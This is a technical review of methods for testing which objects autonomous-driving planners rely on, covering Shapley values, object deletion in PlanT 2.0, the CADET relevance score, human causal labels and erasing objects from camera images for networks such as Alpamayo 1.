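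The two single-object tests can both miss a road user's effect. Suppose a slow car is ahead, and two cars in the next lane each block the way past it. Removing one blocking car leaves the other in the way, and adding one to an empty road changes nothing, so both tests give each blocking car 0. Removing the two together reveals their effect. Their Shapley values are 1/6 each, and the slow car's is 2/3.

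When many road users share the credit, each one's Shapley value can also fall below a fixed threshold for relevance. If ten oncoming cars are each enough to block a left turn, each has a value of only 1/10. Calculating these values also requires running the planner on many unlikely scenes, such as a car stopped in the road without the queue in front of it, and a learned planner may react to these unpredictably.

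So far, researchers have applied Shapley values mainly to networks that forecast the movements of other road users. In *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), Makansi and colleagues found that forecasters trained on popular datasets made almost no use of a road user's neighbours. Jost and colleagues found that newer forecasters use neighbours, but inconsistently. A few neighbours improved the forecast, many made it worse, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In both studies, $v(S)$ measures how good the forecast is. A neighbour that shifts the forecast without making it better or worse would get no credit, so a test of what a planner relies on has to compute $v(S)$ from the plan itself.

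## What do planners that take a list of objects rely on?

Testing many combinations of objects is practical only if each edit is quick and leaves no trace of the original object. Planners that take a list of objects make such edits easy. A tester can remove a van by deleting its entry, move or turn it by changing its position or heading, or make it an ambulance by changing its class.

### How PlanT 2.0 turns a list into a plan

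PlanT 2.0 describes each object as a box with a position, a heading and a speed. The box belongs to one of six classes: vehicle, emergency vehicle, pedestrian, static object, traffic light or stop sign. A linear layer for each class turns the box into an object token. Traffic lights and stop signs appear as boxes at the line where the car must stop, and only while they apply to the car.

The route (20 points, 1 metre apart), the speed limit and the map get one token each. The map covers a 64-metre square and shows only the road and its lane markings, so deleting an object's entry removes all trace of it from the input, apart from the shift in list order that causes PlanT 2.0's noise.

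The tokens pass through eight layers of a transformer, a network in which each token repeatedly takes in a weighted mix of information from the others. Extra output tokens pass through the same layers and become 20 path points and 8 waypoints, which are positions spaced a quarter of a second apart in time. The distance between the third and fourth waypoints sets the speed, so a gap of 2.5 metres means 10 metres per second.

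PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 scenes driven by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's state. On Bench2Drive, it drives nearly as well as PDM-Lite, with a driving score of 92.4 against 97.0. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12 kilometres, it scores 28.6 against PDM-Lite's 61.6 on a scale adjusted for long routes.

### Cones, mailboxes and ambulances

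To find out why, Gerstenecker and colleagues edited individual scenes. In one, a construction site blocks the car's lane, with traffic cones behind a large warning sign. PlanT 2.0 normally steers around it. When they moved the site into the opposite lane, the planned path still swerved as if the site were in the car's own lane, and it also swerved when they moved the site off to the right. When they deleted only the cones, the planner stopped reacting, though the sign was still in the car's way.

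The plan depended on the cones and hardly at all on whether anything blocked the lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which construction sites are the only static obstacles and vary little.

The same researchers later ran similar tests in closed loop (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026, *Fail2Drive*). They built pairs of routes with the same location and traffic that differ by one unfamiliar change. Their score combines the driving score with the share of routes completed successfully. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. The planner also swerved widely around a mailbox on the centreline that did not block its lane, probably because cones stand in a similar place at a construction site. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, its score fell by 69.5%, although the planner received the exact position of every obstacle.

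Each type of scene has only about six pairs of routes, so these figures are rough, but they agree with the results of the open-loop edits. Other networks rely on different cues. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and a laser scanner, fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign.

One type of scene tests whether an object's class matters. In CARLA's standard scenes, the vehicle that crosses an intersection without right of way is an emergency vehicle. Replacing it with an ordinary car noticeably increased PlanT 2.0's collisions. The planner seems to have yielded partly because of the vehicle's class, though the swap may also have changed the vehicle's box size.

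Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used deletion on a much larger scale, removing objects one at a time from more than 80,000 scenes. On straight roads with one lane in each direction, they never found more than one relevant object in a scene. This fits how the expert drives, since it sets its speed by the object directly ahead. But deletion can fail to show that cars in a queue matter, because when the first is removed, the planner still slows for the second.

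### Moving the car itself

PlanT 2.0 receives all positions relative to its own car. Turning the car 15 degrees to the left therefore means turning every object, the route and the map 15 degrees to the right. This changes nearly every token, although the only change to the scene is the car's heading.

Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the car in four scenes where an obstacle blocks the lane and oncoming traffic blocks the way around it. In all four, PlanT 2.0's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, although the traffic was still coming. In the training data, PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, so a turned car nearly always has a clear road ahead. ChauffeurNet had a similar problem at stop signs, where the car's past motion revealed the expert's decision to brake. PlanT 2.0 receives no past motion, but the car's heading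 reveals the decision to overtake.

The planner also barely changed the shape of its path when the car was moved closer to an obstacle. From a moderate distance, the path led safely around it, but from close up the path wasn't steep enough and hit the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, so the training data contain few steeper paths.

In a third scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the self-driving car. PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down before the parked car moved, apparently because this arrangement of parked cars occurs nowhere else in CARLA. But when the researchers placed the self-driving car less than 6 metres from the parked one, the planned speed rose to 36 km/h, which would have caused a collision. CARLA times the pull-out by the self-driving car's speed, so in the training data, the other car is never still parked at that distance. In closed loop,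 braking early delays the pull-out, so the self-driving car can get that close while the other car is still parked.

The researchers also raised the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h while a pedestrian was crossing ahead, and PlanT 2.0's planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The model does not receive the car's speed and seems to infer it from the limit, and a faster car needs more room to stop.

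PlanT 2.0 made some mistakes even in unedited scenes. It sometimes scraped an obstacle by returning to its lane too early. The expert it learned to copy passes obstacles so closely that a small copying error causes a collision. After a crash, PlanT 2.0 often kept accelerating, because the training data contain no crashes.

### Which fixes helped?

Gerstenecker and colleagues show most of their edits on only one to four scenes, so they establish that these faults exist but not how common they are. For most of the faults, they propose more varied training data but don't test whether it helps. They did try shifting and turning the car slightly in the training data, which reduced but did not eliminate the reliance on heading. They give no figure for the improvement. Adding the car's speed to the input might have solved the speed-limit problem, but it made the driving worse overall in preliminary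 experiments.

PlanT 2.0's largest measured gain came from producing a separate path as well as waypoints, which raised its score on the validation routes from 8.1 to 28.6. This shows that the planner drove better, but not that it stopped using any of the shortcuts.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed the expert instead. They stopped PDM-Lite from reacting to road users outside the learner's camera view and made it more cautious where the learner would be uncertain, such as at night. Retraining TransFuser++ on the new demonstrations raised its driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 medium-length routes, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The expert itself drove no better than before. The gain supports the view that the demonstrations cause some of the faults, but an overall score can't show which faults went away.

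### Removing an object inside a camera-based network

Many camera-based networks build something like an object list before they plan. UniAD and VAD first turn the camera images into bird's-eye-view features, a grid in which each cell holds a vector describing a patch of ground. They then form object tokens from this grid. *Hint-AD* (2024) explains that VAD has more of these tokens than there are detected objects, and that a classification score indicates which tokens probably represent real objects. A tester can change the tokens or the grid without changing the images.

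The simplest way to remove an object is to set its vector to zero, as Guo and colleagues do with SparseDrive. But a token of zeros still takes part in the calculation. In an attention layer, the planner averages the tokens with weights proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ scores how well each token matches what the planner is looking for. Suppose that only a pedestrian and the lead car are present and both score 2, so each gets half the weight. In a simple attention layer, zeroing the pedestrian's vector changes its score to 0, and its weight becomes

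$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^2} \approx 0.12$$

The lead car then gets a weight of 0.88, whereas it would get 1 if the pedestrian's token were gone.

Another option is to replace the object's token with an average vector. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) does this with a network's internal units, setting each to its mean over the dataset. An average is closer to what the network normally receives, but the average of many cars and pedestrians may still act like a faint object. Blocking the planner's attention to the token avoids both problems.

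None of these methods removes traces of the object elsewhere in the network. Guo and colleagues process the images once, keep the detection and map outputs, and rerun only the planning stage with one vector set to zero. The network therefore computed every other token with the pedestrian in view. For example, the lead car's token might encode that the car is about to stop, and the planner could respond to that.

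The grid can also retain the object. In *GridDriver* (2026), simple probes partly recovered which areas vehicles occupied from the grid features that the network passes to its language model ($R^2$ of 0.37, where 1 is perfect). Masking the grid cells under the pedestrian does not remove all the information about them. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026), which replaces selected cells with a learned vector, notes that information encoded before the masking remains. Neighbouring cells may already hold some information about the pedestrian.

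Because of this leakage, the plan may still depend on the pedestrian even if zeroing the pedestrian's token has no effect. A large effect may overstate the dependence, because the planner may be reacting to an unfamiliar vector. To check for this, the tester should also zero a token that stands for no object and compare the two responses.

*CausalVAD* (2026) adds random noise to the object or map tokens instead of removing them. Its planner held up better than VAD under heavy noise, which the paper takes as evidence that the planner relies less on spurious links between objects and the map. But a planner that didn't use these tokens at all would also hold up well.

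### Switching off one input at a time

In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing whole inputs from their network, DriveInsight. The network combines bird's-eye-view features from cameras and a laser scanner with information that the CARLA simulator supplies directly, such as a list of obstacles and the state of the traffic lights. They set each input to zero in turn and had the network drive 32 routes of 70 metres.

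| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Route | 20.6 | 29.0 |
| Target point | 32.6 | 47.5 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 | 81.6 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.7 | 80.8 |
| Current speed | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Past speed | 93.9 | 99.6 |
| Map | 94.6 | 99.8 |
| Obstacle list | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| Stop signs | 94.9 | 99.3 |
| Command (such as "left") | 96.6 | 99.1 |

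The obstacle list doesn't seem to matter, but the bird's-eye-view features also contain the obstacles. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that the network tolerates a damaged map because of this kind of overlap, which could also explain the obstacle result. Setting both the list and the features to zero would test this. The traffic-light input has no such backup, since the score fell by almost half without it.

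They also edited inputs instead of setting them to zero, and the two methods gave different results for the route. Setting either the route or the target point to zero had ruined the driving, but editing only one of them had little effect. When they edited both together, the car followed the new directions, even towards the edge of the road. After a single edit, the other input still points the right way, whereas a row of zeros may act as a false instruction, for instance by placing the destination at the car's own position.

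Other edits had the effects one would expect. Changing a green light to red made the car brake before the stop line. When given a false speed of 10 metres per second, the car sped up but still avoided obstacles. Randomly masking the bird's-eye-view features led to more collisions and red-light violations, even when the obstacle list and traffic-light input remained available. The researchers give no rates for these effects.

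Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that masking can also improve driving. When they blocked a trained planner's attention to the outer 20% of the grid on each side, its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 36.4% to 41.4%, while its open-loop error stayed at 1.45 metres. The planner had evidently relied on those distant cells, which made its driving worse.

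They suspect that it had memorised landmarks from the training data. But the mask covered 4,000 of the 10,000 cells at once, so the test doesn't show what in those cells mattered. When they also merged the remaining cells into four-by-four blocks and retrained the planner, the success rate reached 57.4%. That gain could have come from having fewer landmarks to memorise, or from the shorter list of tokens, which may be easier to search.

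### Would the cameras have seen the object?

Tests on PlanT 2.0's perfect list can't show whether cameras would have detected the objects on it. In *Fail2Drive*, the camera-based network HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs. No edit to a perfect list would have exposed this fault. In one scene, by contrast, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

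A list can also leave out things the expert takes into account. On some rural roads, PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit the fence when oncoming cars strayed into its lane. The expert, PDM-Lite, accounts for fences, but PlanT 2.0's input does not include them.

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often detection errors change a planner's decision. They ran the same detector on camera images 320 and 960 pixels wide and passed the results to a rule-based braking planner. The planner's action differed between the two resolutions in 3.5% to 8.6% of frames, depending on the dataset. Deleting objects from the detector's list can't reveal one that the detector missed, so they inserted an imaginary vehicle at each point of a grid on the ground and recorded where it would change the action. They then examined only those regions, and the objects responsible for the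 current action, at the higher resolution. This reduced the disagreement to between 1.3% and 2.5% of frames.

Such a grid would show where a learned planner reacts, which may not be where it should react. With PlanT 2.0, the grid might direct the cameras to harmless mailboxes and away from hay bales blocking the road.

Better perception does not fix a weak planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of the objects in camera view. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, succeeded in 89.7% of the test events, but Diffusion Planner, a learned one, succeeded in only 56.8%.

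## Which objects should change the plan?

The mailbox that PlanT 2.0 swerved around did not block its lane, so few people would defend the swerve. It is harder to judge a planner that slows beside a parked van, which may have learned a useless association or may be leaving room for someone to step out from behind the van. The reliance $r$ could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an outside standard. Some researchers have based that standard on human judgement, others on the geometry and timing of possible collisions.

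### Asking people

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label drives in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. The labellers watched 20-second segments and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording car. They were told to mark a road user when in doubt. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as "causal" if at least one of them marked it. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal by this definition. Of these, 24% were marked by only one labeller, so borderline cases were common.

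The researchers then deleted every road user not labeled as causal and gave the emptier scenes to networks that forecast where the recording car will go. If the labels are right, the driver would have driven the same way without those road users, so the forecast should stay the same. Each network makes six forecasts, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest forecast. In six versions of three network designs, the deletions changed this error by 25% to 38%.

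The 25% to 38% figure averages the absolute change in error in each scene, counting improvements as much as deteriorations, so it does not mean the forecasts became that much worse. For a network called MultiPath++, the average absolute change was 0.141 metres, but the error shrank in 43% of the scenes, and the mean error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few. In one scene, after the deletions, some of the forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road.

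Roelofs and colleagues also tried other deletions. The figures are averages over the six networks.

| Road users deleted | Absolute change in error (m) |
|---|---|
| All causal ones | 0.145 |
| All non-causal ones | 0.131 |
| As many non-causal ones as there are causal ones | 0.051 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |

Deleting causal road users mattered almost three times as much as deleting the same number of others. The forecasters evidently distinguished the two groups to some extent, though distance may explain part of the gap. Causal road users were on average 28 metres away, compared with 49 metres for road users in general.

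Two newer forecasters separate the groups more clearly. Jost and colleagues found that deleting non-causal road users changed their errors by 12.7% and 17.0%, while deleting causal ones changed them by 61.7% and 72.7%. But when they trained one of these forecasters five times, the five versions agreed no more than chance would predict on which non-causal road users improved the forecast.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) used the same labels for a harder test. Forecasters were trained on ordinary scenes and tested on the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal road users, after those road users were hidden. Four forecasters had errors 23% to 35% higher than on the ordinary scenes. A baseline that receives only the car's own past motion also did 6% worse, even though hiding other road users doesn't change its input. Part of the increase therefore comes from the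 scenes themselves.

### Forecasts are not plans

All these networks forecast the recording car's own path, which is easy to confuse with planning it. A forecaster has to predict what the driver did, so anything that tends to accompany the driver's choice is useful evidence. If the cars ahead are all turning right, the lane is probably a turning lane and the driver will probably turn too, even though those cars didn't influence the choice of route. A planner is given the route, so it doesn't need this clue. In one scene from Roelofs and colleagues, the deletions made a forecaster fail to predict the right turn that the driver took. The same deletions might not have affected a planner with the turn in its route.

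They suggest that the forecasters also used parked cars to infer where the road was, although the input included a detailed map. A row of parked cars can show where the road ends even if it doesn't influence the driver, so a road user labelled non-causal can still carry useful information. Other possible explanations are that scenes with few road users are rare in the training data, and that the networks had memorised details of that data. More training data did help, as the relative change for MultiPath++ was 37.0% when it was trained on a tenth of the data and 25.1% when it was trained on all of it.

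A forecast, like a plan, can change while its error stays the same, so Roelofs and colleagues also directly compared the forecasts from before and after a deletion. They divided the ground into half-metre cells and calculated the overlap between the cells crossed in the two forecasts. This comparison ignores speed, so it would miss a deletion that only made the car brake later in the forecast.

*Causal Agents* is therefore evidence about forecasters, and the 25% to 38% figure is weak evidence of how often a planner responds to the wrong object. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) makes a related criticism that the benchmark focuses less on what the self-driving car itself does in closed loop. The labels could still be used to test planners. A tester would delete the non-causal road users, keep the route fixed and compare the plans made with and without them.

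### Labelled one by one, deleted together

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that the labellers judged each road user separately, while the main test deletes all the non-causal ones at once. They also object that the labels leave out indirect effects. Under the labelling rules, for example, labellers faced with a queue of five cars were to mark only the one directly in front of the recording car. The other four count as non-causal, but if all four vanished, the marked car could drive on, and so could the recording car. The recorded path would then no longer be the right answer, and the test would penalise a forecaster for sensibly predicting faster driving.

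To see how often this matters, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians, because a simulator can replay the same scene with any chosen person removed. They picked out neighbours who hardly affected a pedestrian's path when removed one at a time. When they removed three or more of these neighbours together, the pedestrian often took a different path.

The simulator also shows how much a forecast ought to change. Let $E_i$ be the distance by which the simulated path shifts when neighbour $i$ is removed, and $r_i$ the distance by which the forecast shifts. The forecaster's error for that neighbour is

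$$\lvert r_i - E_i \rvert$$

Across six forecasters, this error averaged 0.02 to 0.05 metres for non-causal neighbours and 0.33 to 0.72 metres for neighbours with a direct effect. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasters mainly underestimate the neighbours who do have an effect, especially an indirect one, and that overreaction to non-causal neighbours is a minor problem. The evidence that overreaction is minor is weak, because a forecaster that ignored everybody would have almost no error on non-causal neighbours. The measure also compares only the sizes of the two shifts, so a forecast that moves left when the pedestrian would have moved right can score perfectly.

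*Causal Agents* partly answers the objection. Deleting only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones leaves more of the scene intact, and it still changed the error by 8% to 16%. The simulated crowds also differ from the Waymo scenes in that they averaged 13 people, of whom only one or two were non-causal, whereas 87% of the road users in the Waymo scenes were non-causal. Many of those were presumably parked or far away, and deleting all the cars in a distant car park should not change how anyone drives. But nobody can replay the Waymo scenes without these road users, so it is unclear how much of the 25% to 38% change is due to a fault in the forecasters. Rahimi and colleagues concede that their own labels also come from removing one person at a time, and they leave group effects to later work. The Shapley values that Jost and colleagues use don't settle the matter either,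 because they are calculated by comparing every forecast with the path recorded when everyone was present.

The labelling rules are also ambiguous when either of two pedestrians would be enough to stop the car. Under the rules, a road user is non-causal if the driver would drive the same way without it. Read literally, this makes both pedestrians non-causal, because the driver would still stop if either one were removed. Roelofs and colleagues criticise an earlier removal method for this failure, so they presumably expected people to mark both as causal.

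Human labels are expensive, so a learned substitute is attractive. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) adds a separate network that picks out the influential road users and suppresses the forecaster's attention to the rest. This may make forecasts more robust, but a network that learns this selection from driving data can also learn the associations that a tester wants to find.

### Asking whether a collision is possible

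Guo and colleagues' method, CADET, turns their physical standard into a score. It first divides the reliance $r_i$ on each object by the largest reliance in the scene:

$$I_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

It then rates how plausible it is that the object should matter:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

Here $\pi_i$ reflects whether the object is in the car's path, $\tau_i$ how soon the two could collide, $\omega_i$ the object's class, and $c_i$ the detector's confidence that the object exists. Because the formula takes the larger of $\pi_i$ and $\tau_i$, a car that is about to cut in can score highly before it reaches the lane. The combined score is

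$$s_i = I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the variation of the object's influence between conditions such as sun, rain and night, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this variation. The last factor raises suspicion of an object that affects the plan only in sunshine, for example. CADET flags an object if $s_i$ exceeds 0.5, and exempts any object with $\rho_i$ of at least 0.6.

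In an invented scene without the $\sigma$ term, the scores might be as follows.

| Object | $I$ | $\rho$ | $s$ | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car ahead | 1.00 | 0.80 | exempt | no |
| Billboard | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | yes |
| Van parked at the kerb | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.54 | yes |
| Tree | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | no |

Because CADET divides by the largest reliance, one object in every scene gets an $I$ of 1. On a road with only parked cars in view, it flags the most influential car whenever that car's $\rho$ is below 0.5, even if the car moves the plan by only a centimetre. Requiring $r_i$ to exceed a noise floor would prevent this.

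### Planted shortcuts

Recorded drives don't list the objects a planner should have ignored, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a planner with known faults. It correctly brakes for cars in its path, cars cutting in and pedestrians, but it also brakes for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards in sunshine. They compared how well CADET and three simpler rules flagged these planted shortcuts. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were planted shortcuts, and recall is the share of planted shortcuts that were flagged.

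| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low physical plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Selecting objects by high influence alone also flags real hazards, because the planner rightly brakes for them. Using only low plausibility flags hundreds of trees that the planner ignores. The rule based on varying influence misses the mailboxes, which cause braking in every condition, and flags pedestrians because the planner responds more strongly to them at night, as it should. CADET's F1 score was lower, at 0.61, on a planner with weaker shortcuts.

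The test suits how CADET defines relevance. Nearly all the planted shortcuts stand beside the road, with an average $\rho$ of 0.06 for mailboxes and zero for billboards, while the real hazards average about 0.8. The scenes contain few objects that matter for reasons other than a visible collision course. CADET makes mistakes on the ones they do contain, such as flagging a slow, distant car that is about to cut in.

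The factor $\sigma$ did not affect this result, because each scene shows only one condition. Guo and colleagues instead tested it on 2,000 artificial objects, where it raised the share of condition-dependent shortcuts that CADET found from 19% to 77%. But they had created those shortcuts with a high $\sigma$, so the test shows that the formula uses $\sigma$ but doesn't show that real shortcuts have a high $\sigma$.

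### Auditing a real planner

Guo and colleagues then applied CADET to SparseDrive on 81 frames from nuScenes, covering about 4,000 object tokens. Zeroing a physically relevant object ($\rho \geq 0.6$) changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and zeroing an irrelevant one ($\rho < 0.2$) changed it by 0.5%, a ratio of 9.5 before rounding. So SparseDrive relied mostly on objects that could plausibly matter.

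Within a single frame, however, the most influential irrelevant object changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. Guo and colleagues call this reliance "occasionally severe". But the comparison sets the largest of roughly 40 values in each frame against an average, and the largest of many noisy values tends to be high. Comparing these objects with the most influential of a similar number of empty tokens would show how much of the 4.8% is noise.

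### Tests that a repair cannot fail

CADET can also mask the flagged tokens while the planner runs. Guo and colleagues judge this kind of repair with a stability index, which is 1 if disturbing the irrelevant objects leaves the plan unchanged. They warn that this test can be circular. If the repair masks every object with a low $\rho$ and the test then deletes those same objects, the plan can't change, because the planner already couldn't see them. The index must then be 1. In the synthetic scenes, a repair of this kind scored 1.00. It hid 67% of all objects, and the planner had never relied on most of the hidden ones.

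They therefore added a test that inserts new irrelevant objects without using $\rho$ to choose them. On their standard planner, the index was 0.82 without a repair, 0.97 with CADET and 0.99 with the indiscriminate mask. The new test isn't circular, but it still gives high scores for excessive masking, because a planner that saw nothing would be perfectly stable. A report on a repair also needs to give the share of objects the repair hides (13% for CADET) and whether the planner still brakes for real hazards.

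Only the circular test was possible for SparseDrive, because nobody knows which objects in the recorded frames are truly irrelevant. CADET's mask raised the index from 0.887 to 0.896. Guo and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, so the mask made very little difference to this planner.

Human labels can lead to a milder form of the same problem. Roelofs and colleagues retrained MultiPath++ with some non-causal road users randomly deleted, then tested it by deleting such road users from new scenes. The relative change in error fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%. Even a large fall would have shown only that the network had learned to follow the labels, not that the labels were right.

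### The van and the child behind it

A van parked at the kerb hides a child from the detector, so the child has no token. The van is stationary and outside the car's path, so its $\rho$ is low. If the planner slows down, CADET may flag the van as a shortcut, as in the invented scene above, and the repaired planner would then drive past at full speed. An ambulance approaching from behind poses a similar problem. A driver should make way for it, but CADET gives objects behind the car a $\rho$ near zero.

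The human standard handles both cases better. Its labelling rules cover anything that influences a driver, including what a road user is likely to do next. A careful labeller would mark the van, but another might see only a parked vehicle, so it helps to accept an object that only one labeller in five marks. Physical plausibility is more useful for drawing up a shortlist. CADET flagged 1.6 objects per frame in the SparseDrive audit, few enough for people to check before masking them.

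Even when a planner should slow for a van because someone could be hidden behind it, it may be slowing for another reason, such as the presence of any large object at the kerb. A tester could replace the van with a low, empty trailer of the same length and width, which would hide nobody. The planner should then slow less if it was responding to the hidden space, but would probably slow just as much if it responds to any large object.

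## What happens when an object is erased from the camera image?

When a tester erases a parked van from a camera image, software fills the gap with a guess at what the van was hiding. If a child was standing behind the van, the child will almost certainly be missing from the edited image too.

### The removal pipeline

The method in *What Do They See?*, Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis, has five steps:

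1. An object detector draws a box around each object in the front-camera image.
2. A segmentation model turns each box into a mask, the exact set of pixels that the object covers.
3. An image generator fills the masked region with plausible background. This produces one edited image per object, with all the other objects still in place.
4. The network plans once from the original image and once from each edited image, while its other inputs stay the same.
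5. The tester measures how far each new plan lies from the original one and ranks the objects by that distance.

This pipeline can't test an object that the detector misses. Yang and colleagues instead locate each pedestrian by projecting the dataset's hand-labelled 3D boxes into the image. They also widen the mask by 9 pixels so that no outline of the pedestrian remains.

Even a perfect mask leaves the object's shadow and reflections behind. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* compared three removal tools by asking five people to rate the results. ObjectClear, which also erases shadows, reflections and glare outside the mask, scored highest at 4.61 out of 5, and the others scored 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers still discarded some edits, for instance when the red glow of an erased car's tail lights remained on the road.

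A simulator can draw the same view again without the object, so nothing has to be painted over. *Pictura* (2026) removed road users from simulated camera views this way. The more of a road user was hidden from the camera, the less its removal changed the camera-based network's driving, and removing a fully hidden one changed nothing. A second network, which received information about hidden road users directly, still responded to their removal.

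### Several cameras, video and laser scans

For many networks, erasing an object means editing more than one image. Alpamayo 1 takes four frames from each of four cameras, according to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025). Erasing a pedestrian visible to two of the cameras therefore means editing eight images consistently. If the pedestrian remains in one view, the network can still respond to the pedestrian. If the filled-in background changes from frame to frame, the network may treat the flicker as movement.

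*SceneCrafter* (2025) points out that ordinary inpainting does not produce backgrounds that match across cameras. Its own editing method generates the background for all the views together. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* masks the object separately in each camera, uses a video model to carry the mask through the frames, and corrects the result by hand. This took 1,332 masks for 157 objects. It then erases the objects with a tool that edits single images, because the one video tool it tested, which is designed to keep the background stable over time, got the lowest ratings.

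Yang and colleagues edit only the front camera image and keep only frames in which no other camera shows the pedestrian. This simplifies the edits but excludes many pedestrians at the side of the car.

A laser scanner (LiDAR) adds another difficulty. It measures distance with beams of light, and an object blocks the beams that hit it, leaving an empty strip behind it in the scan. If only the object's own points are deleted, the strip still shows that something was there. *LiDAR-EDIT* (Ho, Thach and Zhu, 2024) therefore masks both the object and the space behind it, and fills them with generated background points. *MultiEditor* (2025) edits the camera images and the laser scan together so that they match.

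DiffusionDriveV2, one of the networks that Yang and colleagues tested, uses a laser scanner. For this network they deleted only the points inside the pedestrian's box, so the empty strip presumably remained. The test may therefore understate how much the network relied on the pedestrian.

### Which removals changed Alpamayo 1's plan?

For *What Do They See?*, the researchers took the most crowded frame from each of 210 nuScenes scenes, made 3,062 removals, and ran Alpamayo 1 on each with three random seeds. They gave the network a single still image from the front camera and set the other camera inputs to zero, which avoided inconsistent edits between views. But NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 mainly on four-camera video and tested it only on that, so its responses here may differ from its normal behaviour. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, accepts varying numbers of cameras, according to NVIDIA's *LLM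 Info* (2026), and might suit this set-up better.

The table gives the average and final displacement of the plan for each kind of object. The last column shows how often an object of that kind was the most influential in its scene.

| Object removed | Removals | Average displacement (m) | Final displacement (m) | Ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 | 1.89 | 19.1 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 | 1.45 | 0 |
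| Truck | 183 | 0.51 | 1.42 | 16.4 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 | 1.40 | 7.7 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 | 1.32 | 7.9 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 3.6 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0 |

If Alpamayo 1 had treated all objects alike, each would have ranked first about 6.9% of the time. Buses and trucks ranked first more than twice that often, and cars somewhat less often. A few large responses raise the averages. Removing a car moved the plan by less than 6 centimetres on average for a quarter of the cars, but by 7.8 metres for one car.

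Traffic lights had more influence than cars or people, although they take up little of the image. Among the lights whose colour the researchers could identify, only 119 of 531, erasing a red light moved the plan by 0.76 metres on average and erasing a green one by 0.23 metres. A network that obeys traffic lights should respond this way, since it may have no reason to wait once the red light is gone. But the displacement doesn't show whether the plan moved forwards. The plan for a car waiting at a light may also be unusually easy to disturb, because any edit that makes the network plan to set off produces a large displacement. Erasing another small object, such as a street sign, from the same red-light images would test this.

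Objects that covered more of the image tended to have more influence, though the correlation was weak (0.22). The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, the second-ranked 13,932, and those below fifth place fewer than 5,000. The researchers conclude that physically larger objects matter more, but an object also looks larger when it is close, and close objects usually deserve more attention. Erasing a larger area also adds more painted background, which could itself affect the plan.

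Some of the rankings are hard to defend. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

Across the three seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there, and 5.7% of all objects kept their exact rank. This is still better than chance. If 15 objects in a scene were ranked at random, an object in the top three of one run would have a 20% chance of being in the top three of one other run, and a 4% chance of being there in both other runs.

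The researchers take the instability as a sign that Alpamayo 1 rarely relies on any single object. Random variation in the trajectories the model samples could also cause it. Measuring how much the trajectories vary across repeated runs on the unedited images would show whether it does. The averages by object class are more reliable than any single ranking, at least for the common classes.

### Five exams for six networks

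Yang and colleagues' test, the Check-Up, uses three versions of each frame: the original, one without the pedestrian, and one darkened to resemble night. For the night version, they reduce the brightness and colour and add a blue tint and noise. They ran the test on six publicly released networks. LTF and DiffusionDrive use a front-camera image, and DiffusionDriveV2 also uses the laser scan. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 are vision-language-action models.

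| Exam | What it measures | Passing score |
|---|---|---|
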